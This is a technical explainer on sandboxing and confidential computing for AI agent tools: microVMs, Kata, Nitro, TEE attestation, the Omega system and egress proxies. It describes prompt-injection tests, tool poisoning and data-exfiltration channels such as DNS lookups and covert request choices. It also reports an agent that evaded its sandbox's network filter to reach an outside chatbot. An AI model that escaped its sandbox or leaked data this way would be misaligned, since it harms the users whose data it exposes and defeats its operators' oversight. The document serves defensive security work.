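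A virtual machine seems better than the Sentry for containing hostile code. The guest exchanges data with the host through a handful of simple devices, and the processor enforces the limits on memory, whereas the Sentry has to imitate a large part of Linux correctly while an attacker chooses the inputs. But this argument is based on the designs, and there isn't much experimental evidence for it. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on securing what agents execute and found that researchers almost never compare defences on a shared benchmark.

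### Kata Containers

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, a system that places containers on a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. Kubernetes handles containers in groups called pods, which Red Hat's *About OpenShift sandboxed containers* describes as sets of resources that several containers can share.

Kata Containers is an open-source project that gives each pod its own small virtual machine. When Kubernetes creates a pod, Kata boots a guest kernel, and a helper program inside the guest then starts the containers. Kata can use Firecracker or several other programs to run the virtual machine. The developer keeps the same container packages and Kubernetes commands, and selects Kata with a setting on the pod.

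Kata's boundary surrounds the pod, so containers in the same pod still share a kernel, although it is no longer the host's. If the hospital put the Python interpreter and the third-party document converter in one pod, Kata would help protect the host from both, but the converter could attack the interpreter through the guest kernel. The two should therefore run in separate pods. gVisor's boundary on Google's service also surrounds the pod, and Google Cloud advises customers to consider this when they group containers.

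A separate kernel also limits the damage from accidents. Fupan Li, a Kata contributor at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, told the trade publication The Stack that a kernel crash stays inside the pod's virtual machine, and that one pod can't use up the process numbers or open-file slots that the others need. Model-written code can cause either problem by mistake. The Stack also reports that IBM runs its customers' shell commands in Kata and has begun to use it for MCP servers and agent-generated code.

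Kata needs a machine that can run virtual machines, and a rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already. Some providers let customers run one virtual machine inside another, though this adds overhead. AWS's *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* instead uses "bare metal" instances, which are whole physical machines. gVisor doesn't need the processor's virtualization features, so it can run on an ordinary rented server.

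### Cloud services for agent code

In 2026, AWS released two services that do this work for the customer. The first, Lambda MicroVMs, came out in June and runs on Firecracker, according to AWS (2026). AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* explains how it works. The developer uploads code and a recipe for building a container. Lambda follows the recipe, starts the application and saves a snapshot of its memory and disk. Each new microVM resumes from the snapshot with the application already running, which avoids most of the usual start-up delay. Every user or session gets a separate microVM, which can last up to eight hours and pause when nobody is using it.

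MicroVMs started from the same snapshot begin with identical memory. If the application generates a random encryption key or loads a password before Lambda takes the snapshot, every copy will contain it. AWS warns that applications that create unique content, open connections or load temporary data during start-up may need to use hooks that the service provides. The hospital should load patient data and secrets only after a session has begun.

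The boundary also surrounds a session rather than a single tool call, so files and running processes persist from one call to the next. This is convenient for long analyses. But if the hospital converted many letters in one session, a malicious letter could leave behind a program that reads every letter after it. Using a new microVM for each letter would prevent this.

A customer can also run just an agent's tools in the service, while the agent itself runs elsewhere. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup where Anthropic hosts the model and the agent loop, and the tool calls run in the customer's microVM. The files can stay in the microVM, but the tools' results still go to Anthropic.

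AWS introduced the second service, Nitro Sandboxes, in November 2026 and listed it among the new releases in its weekly roundup of 16 November. AWS says the service gives each container or Kubernetes pod the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. Nitro is the hardware and software that runs AWS's rented servers, which the company calls instances. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that the customer's instance starts a sandbox and supplies its processors and memory, but the sandbox runs beside the instance rather than inside it. The Nitro hypervisor separates the two directly. Customers therefore get a virtual machine for each pod without nesting or bare-metal servers, and AWS charges nothing extra for the feature.

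Nitro Sandboxes have two modes. The "isolated" mode protects the instance and its other workloads from the sandbox, and the "confidential" mode also protects the sandbox from the instance's administrators. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), a sandbox can't have direct access to a graphics processor (GPU), and on some instances it gets only half the usual computing power.

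Google's equivalent is Agent Sandbox, an extension to Kubernetes for workloads such as code execution and agents that must keep their state. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* describes the version on Google's Kubernetes service as based on gVisor, while The Stack says that Agent Sandbox supports both gVisor and Kata. These accounts are compatible, but gVisor and Kata put very different barriers around the tool, so a buyer should check which one a given set-up uses. Google Cloud's documentation recommends its sandbox feature for agents that generate and run code without supervision. Agent Sandbox can also run outside Google's cloud. AWS Labs' *agent sandbox* has example configurations that run the same agent on AWS, in a standard container or under gVisor.

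### What AWS proved about its hypervisor

Customers of any of these services have to trust a hypervisor they can't inspect. AWS has tried to strengthen the case for its own with a mathematical proof. In December 2025, it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program that runs beneath the rest of the Nitro hypervisor. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine controls the second set of memory tables, which determine what each virtual machine can reach. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the other parts of the hypervisor must use a narrow interface to the engine and can't access customers' memory directly. A bug in those parts is therefore much less likely to expose a customer's data.

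The AWS team wrote a precise specification of the engine and used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify the code against it. The proofs show that the code they cover meets the specification, always finishes and never makes an invalid memory access. The models and proofs came to about 330,000 lines when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work in 2026, up from 260,000 in Mulligan's announcement.

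They also prove confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality proof compares two copies of a machine that differ only in the private memory of one virtual machine, which holds patient 1's record in one copy and patient 2's in the other. If both copies carry out the same operations, an observer outside that virtual machine can't tell them apart, except through information that the specification deliberately allows out. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

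The proof is much stronger than testing because it applies to every possible input and sequence of the operations it covers. So far, those operations include the requests that create, run and shut down virtual machines, and some of the engine's handling of forbidden memory accesses. Chong and colleagues plan to extend the proof to the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, and to the virtual interrupt controller, which signals to a guest that a device needs attention. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described and that the Rust compiler translates the code correctly.

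Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which is generous because the proof covers only one component. That component was the right one to start with, since it enforces the isolation. A proof checker can't establish whether the specification matches what customers mean by isolation. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would help customers judge this.

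AWS has released the engine on instances with its Graviton5 processor. Nitro Sandboxes also run on instances with other processors, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to a tool in a Nitro Sandbox. Even where the engine is running, the document converter can upload a letter to the converter's maker over a permitted connection without violating the engine's specification.

### What a virtual machine leaves open

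InfoQ claims that with Lambda MicroVMs, a container escape in one session can't reach another session or the host. This is fair for escapes that exploit flaws in a shared kernel, as long as Firecracker and KVM are not themselves compromised. But a virtual machine doesn't by itself make a tool safe, because most tools are useful only with openings in its boundary, and an attacker can use those openings without breaking out of the virtual machine.

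Shared folders are the most common example. The setup in Fedora Magazine's guide gives the microVM write access to the developer's real project folder, so the agent can delete the developer's work or plant a harmful build script, just as it could in Zed's sandbox. The same folder contains the files that define the microVM. An agent could edit them to share more of the host's files the next time the microVM starts, for example. Keeping those files elsewhere would prevent this. To protect the project itself, the developer could review changes before they take effect, as Sandlock allows. The guide warns that a microVM is "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full virtual machine or one in the cloud for software that might be dangerous.

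A separate kernel also doesn't stop code inside the microVM from misusing credentials it can reach. The setup in the same guide stores the agent's login for Claude in a folder that persists between sessions, so any program that runs in the microVM under the agent's account can read it. AWS's example for Lambda MicroVMs attaches an "execution role", a set of permissions to use other AWS services. If the hospital gave this role access to all its stored letters, hostile code in the microVM could fetch every one of them with valid requests. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), an article about an AWS tool that adds rules for individual actions, says that isolation does not affect how an agent uses a tool once the tool is inside the sandbox.

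Network access works the same way. According to AWS's guide to Lambda MicroVMs, customers can connect a microVM to the public internet or to their own private network. Private network access can be more dangerous than open internet access, because older internal systems often trust any machine that can reach them. The Python interpreter might still be able to delete the hospital's appointments database even if it can't attack the host.

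Some tools also need real hardware. A document converter that recognises text in scans would probably run faster on a GPU. The usual way to provide one is "passthrough", which gives the virtual machine direct access to the physical card. According to LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, an interview with a company that sells GPU isolation, this bypasses the host's operating system to get nearly the full speed of the card. The host can then no longer check each request as it can with an imitated device, so safety depends on the card, its internal software and a hardware unit that limits which memory the card can reach. Nitro Sandboxes don't offer GPU passthrough, which is inconvenient but avoids this problem.

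Even when nobody has chosen to connect two virtual machines, they may share a processor core, and one may then be able to infer something about the other's data from small differences in timing. This is called a side-channel attack. The hardware boundary around Kata's virtual machines controls access to memory but doesn't stop two guests from sharing a core or its cache, so The Stack's article is too optimistic when it says that the boundary naturally mitigates these attacks. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a more direct remedy, which is to keep different customers' instances from sharing cores or the caches closest to them. The same caution probably explains why Nitro Sandboxes get only half the computing power on processors where two threads normally share a core, since leaving one thread idle would keep two sandboxes from sharing it.

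The hospital can close most of these openings for the Python interpreter. It can start a new microVM for each job, copy in only the data the job needs, and provide no credentials, network connection or shared folder. When the job ends, it can copy out the results and delete the microVM. The document converter can run the same way, with a new microVM for each letter. The patient analysis could too, but the cloud provider could still read its memory unless the processor hid it.

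## How do confidential containers protect a tool from the machine it runs on?

The hospital needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) to hide the patient records from the cloud provider. A TEE is a processor feature that protects a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. A confidential VM uses a TEE to protect a whole virtual machine. A confidential container runs inside a confidential VM, and developers manage it with ordinary container tools.

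Cryptographers have also found ways to compute on data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust the processor. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too much for large models that have to respond to a user. A TEE decrypts the data inside the processor, so programs can run at nearly normal speed.

### Encrypted memory

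AMD's technology for confidential VMs is SEV-SNP. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that each AMD server processor contains a much smaller processor with its own firmware, the AMD Secure Processor. When a confidential VM starts, the Secure Processor generates a random encryption key and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that handles all memory traffic. The controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. The hypervisor can't access the key, so an administrator who copies the patient records out of memory gets only ciphertext. The server processor also encrypts the VM's registers, which hold the values it is working on, before returning control to the hypervisor.

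Encryption alone would let the hypervisor tamper with the data. Suppose a patient withdraws consent at noon and the analysis updates the consent list in its memory. A hypervisor that had copied the encrypted page that morning could put the old copy back, which would decrypt correctly and show the consent still in place. The hypervisor could also edit the second set of address tables, which it controls, so that the VM reads the wrong page.

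SEV-SNP guards against both with the Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each page of physical memory and the address that VM uses for it. The processor checks the table on every relevant memory access. If the hypervisor tries to write to one of the VM's pages, the processor blocks the write. If the hypervisor swaps in a different page, the VM's next access to that address triggers a fault that the VM can detect.

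Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA also protect whole virtual machines. On Intel processors, a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, manages the address tables for a confidential VM's private memory, and the hypervisor can change them only through the module. Arm calls a protected virtual machine a realm. A program called the Realm Management Monitor manages the realm's address tables, and the processor stops the hypervisor from reading or writing the realm's pages. Asad and colleagues think such designs differ from SEV-SNP mostly in naming and firmware details.

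In all three designs, the host still decides when the VM runs. The hypervisor starts the VM on a processor core, and the VM runs until an event such as an interrupt returns control to the hypervisor, which then chooses when to resume it. The hypervisor also supplies the memory, disk and network connection, so it can withhold them or shut the VM down at any time. Encryption can't prevent this, since the host also controls the machine's power. If the hospital needs the analysis available around the clock, it has to arrange that by other means, such as a second provider.

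The protection also covers only the VM's memory. Anything the analysis saves to disk or sends over the network passes through equipment the host controls, so software in the VM has to encrypt it first.

### How tool D gets its key

Encrypted memory is little use if the provider can start a different program in the confidential VM, or run the right program in an ordinary VM and claim the VM is confidential. Attestation addresses this with hardware-signed evidence of the software that a protected environment loaded.

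Suppose the hospital stores encrypted patient records at the cloud provider and keeps the key on its own server. The server runs Trustee, a program from the Confidential Containers project. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee consists of three services. A key broker communicates with the confidential VM and releases secrets, an attestation service checks the hardware's evidence, and a third service stores reference values, which are the measurements the hospital expects.

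The analysis would get its key as follows:

1. As the confidential VM starts, the Secure Processor measures it by computing a hash of its initial memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
2. The analysis asks for the key to the patient records. A helper program in the VM, the attestation agent, contacts the key broker, which replies with a new random number.
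3. The agent creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the random number and passes the result to the Secure Processor. The Secure Processor puts this hash in a report beside the measurement, and signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip itself.
4. The attestation service verifies that the signature traces back to AMD's certificates and that the measurement matches the hospital's reference value. It should also check the version of the chip's firmware and that the VM isn't in a debugging mode that would let the host read its memory.
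5. The service checks that the report is fresh, meaning that it contains the random number that the broker has just sent. Without this check, the provider could save a genuine report and present it again after replacing the VM.
6. The key broker applies the hospital's release policy. If the policy allows it, the broker encrypts the key to the patient records with the temporary public key and sends it to the VM, which can now decrypt the records.

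The temporary key prevents a relay attack. All these messages pass through the provider's network, so the provider could otherwise forward the broker's random number to a genuine copy of the analysis, return that copy's report and take the key in the broker's reply. Because the report includes a hash of the VM's temporary public key, only the VM that requested the report can decrypt the reply.

A sample release policy from Confidential Containers releases a secret to any SEV-SNP guest whose evidence passes its checks, which would be too loose for the patient records. The project's *Design Overview* explains that all workloads use the same guest image, which makes the image easier to check but means that its measurement doesn't identify the tool. If the hospital also ran the third-party document converter in a confidential container, the converter could satisfy the same policy and receive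 the key. The hospital's policy should therefore also check the pod's configuration, which can specify the exact container image and can be covered by the attestation.

The hospital also has to keep the reference values up to date. Whenever it changes something the measurement covers, such as the guest's kernel, it has to add a new value before the new version can obtain the key. If the old version had a security flaw, the hospital also has to delete the old value, or the provider could start that version and exploit the flaw.

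### The Confidential Containers project

Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others started Confidential Containers in 2021 to make TEEs usable from Kubernetes. In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) announced that it had accepted the project at its "incubating" level, the stage before graduation. Microsoft Azure, AMD, NVIDIA and Alibaba also support it.

The project builds on Kata Containers, which already gives each pod its own virtual machine. The project makes that virtual machine confidential, but this isn't enough by itself, because Kata trusts the host in ways that a confidential container can't.

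In Kata, the host downloads the container image and shares its files with the guest, so the host could read or alter the analysis program before it starts. Confidential Containers instead downloads and unpacks the image inside the guest. The hospital can also encrypt the image, and the guest then has to pass attestation to get the decryption key.

Kata also accepts commands from outside. Requests from the Kubernetes control plane, the central software that assigns pods to machines, reach a program in the guest called the Kata agent. One of these requests, `kubectl exec`, runs a command in a running container. Administrators use it to diagnose faults, but anyone who took over the control plane could use it to print the patient records. Memory encryption wouldn't help, because the command would run inside the confidential VM, where the records are unencrypted.

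To prevent this, Confidential Containers includes a policy engine in the guest that checks the host's requests. According to a presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the policy should reject requests by default and allow only those the pod needs. For example, it can require a specific hash for the container image while allowing some variation in the settings that Kubernetes fills in. The `genpolicy` tool can generate the policy from the pod's description.

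This guest policy limits what the host can ask the VM to do. It is separate from the release policy on the hospital's Trustee server, which sets which VMs can have the key. NVIDIA advises users to make attestation cover the guest policy as well. Otherwise the host could substitute a policy that allows everything, and the VM would still pass attestation.

The default guest policy has been a weakness. According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, the default allowed all requests, which created a significant risk that customers would leave the equivalent of `kubectl exec` enabled in production. The entry includes a plan to make the default restrictive. A permissive policy is easy to miss because encryption and attestation still work normally.

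*Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) warns that users still have to understand their own workloads' security needs, including where logs go. If the patient analysis prints a name in an error message and Kubernetes collects its logs, the name leaves the protected memory.

The project draws its boundary around each pod as a compromise. Drawing it around the whole server would include much of Kubernetes' own software in the trusted computing base, while drawing it around each container would force related containers to communicate through the untrusted host. As with ordinary Kata pods, the boundary doesn't separate containers in the same pod, so the patient analysis should have its own pod.

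Most confidential hardware also can't start a confidential VM inside another virtual machine, which is a problem for a hospital that rents virtual servers. Confidential Containers has a "peer pods" mode for this case. It has the cloud provider start the confidential VM as a separate machine, and Kubernetes manages the pod as if it were running locally.

Support is less mature on Arm. Arm's *Confidential Containers* describes the same process of attestation and key release. Linaro's *Build and run CoCo/Kata Container with RME Support* demonstrates confidential containers in a realm, but on an emulator, which imitates the processor in software and so provides no real protection.

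### Attestation by AWS

AWS offers attestation that relies on its own Nitro system instead of a report signed by the processor. The older of its two services, Nitro Enclaves, isolates a protected environment, called an enclave, from the rest of a customer's instance. According to AWS, the enclave has its own kernel, which the instance's kernel can't access. The Nitro hypervisor signs a document containing the enclave's public key and hashes of its software. The enclave can then use AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) to decrypt files.

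AWS (2025) introduced EC2 instance attestation in September 2025. It applies to whole instances, including those with GPUs. The customer builds a machine image and records its measurement. NitroTPM then measures what an instance has loaded, and KMS can block the use of a key unless the measurements match. AWS says that before this, customers could configure an instance to shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a particular instance had that configuration.

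| Mechanism | What produces the evidence | Who is kept out | Whom the hospital must trust |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Confidential VM (SEV-SNP, TDX or CCA) | The processor and its firmware | The host's administrators and software | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the server |
| Nitro Enclaves | AWS's hypervisor | The instance's administrators and software | AWS |
| EC2 instance attestation | AWS's NitroTPM | The customer's own administrators, if the image excludes them | AWS |

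Either AWS service would defend well against a dishonest administrator at the hospital, but both are a poor fit for tool D because the hospital wants to exclude the provider. AWS would supply the hypervisor, the evidence about the software and, through KMS, the service that protects the key. The proofs about AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine make an accidental leak less likely, but the hospital would still depend on AWS to run the engine as described.

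### Omega

Giving each agent its own confidential VM makes startup slow and uses a lot of memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system that runs many agents in a single confidential VM, along with the language model they use. Omega has to protect the agents from the host and from each other, and control what they do.

Omega separates the software in the VM with SEV-SNP's privilege levels. The Reverse Map Table can record which levels may access each page of memory, so the processor can stop less privileged software from reading or changing more privileged software. Omega uses three levels:

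- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor that measures the other software as it loads and sets the memory permissions.
- Level 1 contains the platform, which handles storage, GPUs and the network, and the orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks their actions against policies.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the language model.

Each agent runs in a sandbox with its own memory and no direct access to the network or storage, so it must request anything outside the sandbox through the platform. Because all the agents run at privilege level 2, their separation from one another depends on address tables that the platform sets up, not on privilege levels. A bug in the platform could therefore expose one agent's data to another.

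Confidential VMs normally protect only the main processor's memory, but a language model usually runs on a GPU. Omega uses NVIDIA's H100, which has a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory from the host. The platform checks the GPU's attestation evidence and then sets up an encrypted channel. The GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way. In such a system, the hospital could pass the results of the patient analysis to a model inside the same protected environment, so neither the cloud provider nor an outside model company would need to see them.

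Omega is also designed to prove to the user which model, agent and policy produced an answer. Full attestation for every request would be too slow. In the Omega team's tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, but only about 0.2 seconds for a request's input and output. Omega therefore uses "differential attestation". The user verifies the platform and GPU once. Omega measures the model and agent when it first loads them and stores the results. For each later request, it measures only the new parts, such as the input, the user's policy and the answer, and combines these measurements with the stored ones in one report.

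Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check this scheme. They proved that if the report passes verification, a genuine copy of Omega computed the answer and the attacker learned neither the request nor the answer. They assumed that the attestation of the processor and GPU works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies its components.

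Omega adds a policy language to control an agent's actions, which attestation doesn't do. A rule can restrict which server an agent contacts and which function it calls, with what arguments and how often, or it can require the user's approval. The hospital might let an agent call the patient analysis once per request and send the result only to the hospital's own server. The orchestrator checks every tool call and every message to another agent. The agents run at a lower privilege level, so in the full design they can't change the rules or bypass the check. Omega also records actions and policy decisions in a log that makes later tampering detectable.

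The researchers tested the policies with a modified version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. They put malicious instructions in the agent's context and grouped the attacks into five types, each with 20 user requests. In one, the user asks to buy a guitar and the injected text says that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The agents used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The results are averages over ten runs.

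| Attack | Success without Omega's policies | Success with them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sending private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a legitimate action | 90% | 0% |
| Opening a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the user's task, such as the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user rejects it |

The zeros are less impressive than they look because the researchers wrote the attacks, the mock tools and the policies, and each policy forbade what its attack was meant to do. The test shows that Omega enforces its rules, but not that a hospital could write rules to stop an attack it hadn't thought of. The last zero also depends on the user noticing that the amount has changed.

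Even when the policies stopped the harmful action, the attack often disrupted the task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal use, 71.2% with the malicious text and 81% with both the text and the policies. The rate for a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76% to 18.3% with the malicious text, and the policies raised it only to 27.3%. The policies helped because Omega's feedback identified the refused action, so the model could sometimes try another.

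The tested prototype also lacked the privilege levels and the monitor's measured start-up, both important parts of the design. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. In the tests, each turn took on average 7% longer than with agents in ordinary VMs and 36% longer than with containers. Both baselines used a GPU with its confidential mode off. These are plausible estimates of the slowdown, but the tests provide no evidence that the levels would contain a hostile agent. Omega is a promising design, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as a tested product yet.

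### Honest hardware, dishonest tools

Omega's threat model assumes that once a component has passed its checks, it behaves according to its measurement. Bodea and colleagues therefore list attestation as the defence against "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions. Attestation can detect changes to a tool that the hospital has already reviewed, but not a tool that was malicious from the start, because its measurement would match the reference value. Asad and colleagues, who describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", make the same point about a virtual machine image with a back door.

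The measurement also describes the software only as it started. If a malicious file exploited a flaw in the patient analysis an hour later, the attacker would control a program that already has the key. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum state that a TEE doesn't protect data from an adversary inside it.

The hospital should therefore restrict tool D inside the confidential VM as well. A Landlock ruleset could limit the files it opens, and a seccomp filter could stop it from creating network sockets. A separate program in the VM would fetch the key and the encrypted records. Network limits are more reliable inside the VM than on the host, since the provider can switch off any firewall it runs.

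A confidential VM can't protect data once it reaches another company's tool, because that company has to decrypt the data to use it. Forough and colleagues place external tools and services outside the trust boundary, even when the agent's model, memory and credentials are inside it. The hospital could require the other company to run its service in a TEE and attest it. Otherwise, the hospital would be relying on a contract.

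### Physical attacks and the chip makers' reply

In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat its memory protection with cheap equipment. KU Leuven reports that its researchers' Battering RAM attack used a device costing less than 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to servers with newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted secret keys from a confidential VM on one of AMD's newest processors. On Intel machines, they obtained keys that let them forge attestation reports. They could also run GPU workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

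The chip makers replied that these attacks are outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address.

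The chip makers had published their exclusions in advance, and an attacker who has only software access to the host can't carry out a physical attack on it. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and keeps the hardware, so under SEV-SNP's threat model the customer trusts that company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. For the hospital, a confidential VM is a strong defence against an intruder or a rogue administrator who works remotely, but a much weaker one against a provider willing to open the server.

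An attacker who forges attestation doesn't need physical access to the hospital's server. They could extract a key from their own machine and use it to sign false evidence about any other machine. A key broker that accepts every genuine chip might then give an unprotected program the key to the patient records. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, or verifying that the hardware is in a trusted cloud. They expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, since Intel has told them that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

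Chip makers sometimes respond to attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD still released firmware updates for it in December 2025. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD also added a memory check at start-up, and the attestation report shows whether the check has run.

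*Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes an attack on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, that uses only software and needs no physical access. The researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Asad and colleagues say that this kind of extraction lets an attacker forge attestation reports for those chips. This is more serious for the hospital than a physical attack, because it undermines the protection against privileged software that SEV-SNP is meant to provide.

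A host can also learn something from a confidential VM without breaking its encryption, because the two share parts of the processor. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google found that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a VM's pattern of memory accesses. Intel responded to their paper in *TDXRay* (2026), saying that software inside the VM can prevent this by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends methods such as constant-time algorithms, whose timing doesn't depend on secret data. Such methods are common in cryptographic software but would be hard to apply to a patient analysis built from ordinary Python libraries.

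The hospital can reduce some of these risks through its release policy. It can refuse Milan processors, require current firmware and the start-up memory check, and release the key only to processors on a list it has agreed with the provider.

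## How are a tool's connections and credentials controlled at the sandbox's edge?

Suppose the hospital runs the document converter, tool C, in a new microVM for each letter. To recognise the text in a scan, the converter must download a language pack from its maker's server, `packs.example.com`, using a licence key. If the sandbox permits this connection, the converter could also use it to send the letter to that server.

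An egress proxy can make this opening much narrower. It is a program outside the sandbox that all outgoing connections must pass through, so the hospital can check each one. The proxy can also hold the licence key, so the converter never has it.

### Rules by address, domain and request

The simplest rule lists numerical internet addresses. A firewall can enforce it without reading the traffic's contents. But big services change their addresses often, and many unrelated websites can share one address if the same company delivers their pages. A rule that allows the language-pack server's address might therefore allow an attacker's site too.

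Most egress proxies use domain names instead. Whoever owns a domain chooses the address it leads to, so an attacker could point a harmless-looking name at 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines can fetch temporary credentials. The attacker could also supply one address when the proxy checks the name and another when it connects. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system whose proxy handles both attacks by looking up the name once, refusing private and internal addresses even if the name is on the allowed list, and connecting to the exact address it checked. Sandlock prevents its own race in much the same way.

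Looking up a domain name can also leak data. If the converter looks up `patient-4471.attacker.example`, the attacker's name server receives the patient's number as part of the query. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through such lookups, which the sandbox's network filter didn't cover. A microVM in Tracekit Box has no network card and can't make lookups. If a program asks for a domain that isn't on the list, the proxy waits for a person to approve it before looking up the name.

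The most precise rules cover the request itself. An HTTP request has a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it, and a path that identifies the item on the server. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* reports that the company's agent sandbox of the same name can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it, for both ordinary web requests and MCP messages.

| Type of rule | Example for the converter | What it leaves open |
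| :- | :- | :- |
| Address | Connect only to 192.0.2.10 on port 443 | Other sites at that address, and any upload to the right one |
| Domain | Connect only to `packs.example.com` | Any upload to that domain |
| Method and path | Send only GET requests for items under `/packs/` | Data hidden in permitted requests |

Even the last rule lets some data out. If the maker offers 32 language packs, the converter's choice of pack conveys five bits, so seven requests are enough to send a ten-digit patient number to a maker who knows the code. Longer messages could go in the request's headers, the labelled lines that accompany it, unless the proxy restricts those too. The hospital could avoid this by downloading all 32 packs itself, copying them to the converter and giving the converter no network connection. It needs the proxy only if the maker's licence or the size of the packs rules this out.

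### What encryption hides

Almost all web traffic now uses HTTPS, which encrypts each request's method, path, headers and contents. A proxy that forwards this traffic without decrypting it can read only the host, the port and the server name that the client gives in its opening message, so it can't enforce rules more specific than the domain.

A client could get around that rule by asking the proxy for an allowed domain and then giving a different server name in the opening message of the encrypted connection. A machine that serves many sites might then connect the client to the second site. Tracekit Box requires the two names to match and refuses clients that encrypt the server name. The request inside the encrypted connection also names the site, but the proxy can't check that name without decrypting the connection.

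The proxy has to impersonate the server to decrypt a request, so the hospital sets up the sandbox to trust certificates that the proxy issues. When the converter connects to `packs.example.com`, the proxy presents its own certificate for that name, decrypts the request, checks it, and forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. Red Hat says OpenShell inspects web requests this way. By default, Tracekit Box does this only for servers that need one of the hospital's keys. It has an option to inspect every permitted HTTPS connection, but this breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate.

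However, a proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything the tool sends through it, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the hospital routed the patient analysis through such a proxy on the cloud provider's ordinary machine, the provider could read the data that the confidential VM had hidden.

Inspection also can't make an unsuitable domain safe. An attacker may have an account on the same service as the hospital, which is why Anthropic warns against allowing github.com. Ghosh gives a less obvious example, a public service that fetches code packages for Go programmers. If a program in the sandbox requests a package under the attacker's domain, the service contacts that domain and passes on any data hidden in the package's name, even though the sandbox connected only to a permitted host. Ghosh's only remedy is a shorter list of permitted hosts. That doesn't protect the hospital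 from the converter's maker, the party it distrusts, because the maker's server has to be on the list.

### Keys that the tool never holds

If the converter has the licence key in its memory, a malicious library in the converter can copy it. Credential injection avoids this by giving the converter a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests.

In Tracekit Box, the placeholder is a random string. The hospital ties the real key to exact host names and to one header. When a request to one of those hosts has the placeholder in that header, the proxy replaces it with the real key. If the proxy finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request. A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox. OpenShell also substitutes keys, but only after checking both the connection and the tool's right to use the key. Cloudflare's *Sandbox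 lifecycle* similarly advises customers to keep credentials in the application that controls a sandbox, outside the microVM where the untrusted code runs.

A server can expose the key by repeating it in its reply, as some do in error messages. Tracekit Box therefore removes the key from replies, including copies in common encodings. Ghosh tested the system with large amounts of malformed input and found nine flaws, all since fixed. In the worst one, a request sent to an approved host could name a different site as its target, and the proxy would still attach the real key. If the approved host forwarded requests to the site they named, the attacker would have received the key, and the log would have shown only the approved host.

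Injection stops hostile code from stealing a key but not from misusing it, because the code can still make requests that the proxy approves. The hospital should therefore use keys with narrow permissions and also restrict which methods and paths requests can use. It can also limit how long a key works. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that HashiCorp Vault, a program for managing secrets, integrates with OpenShell and can issue short-lived credentials.

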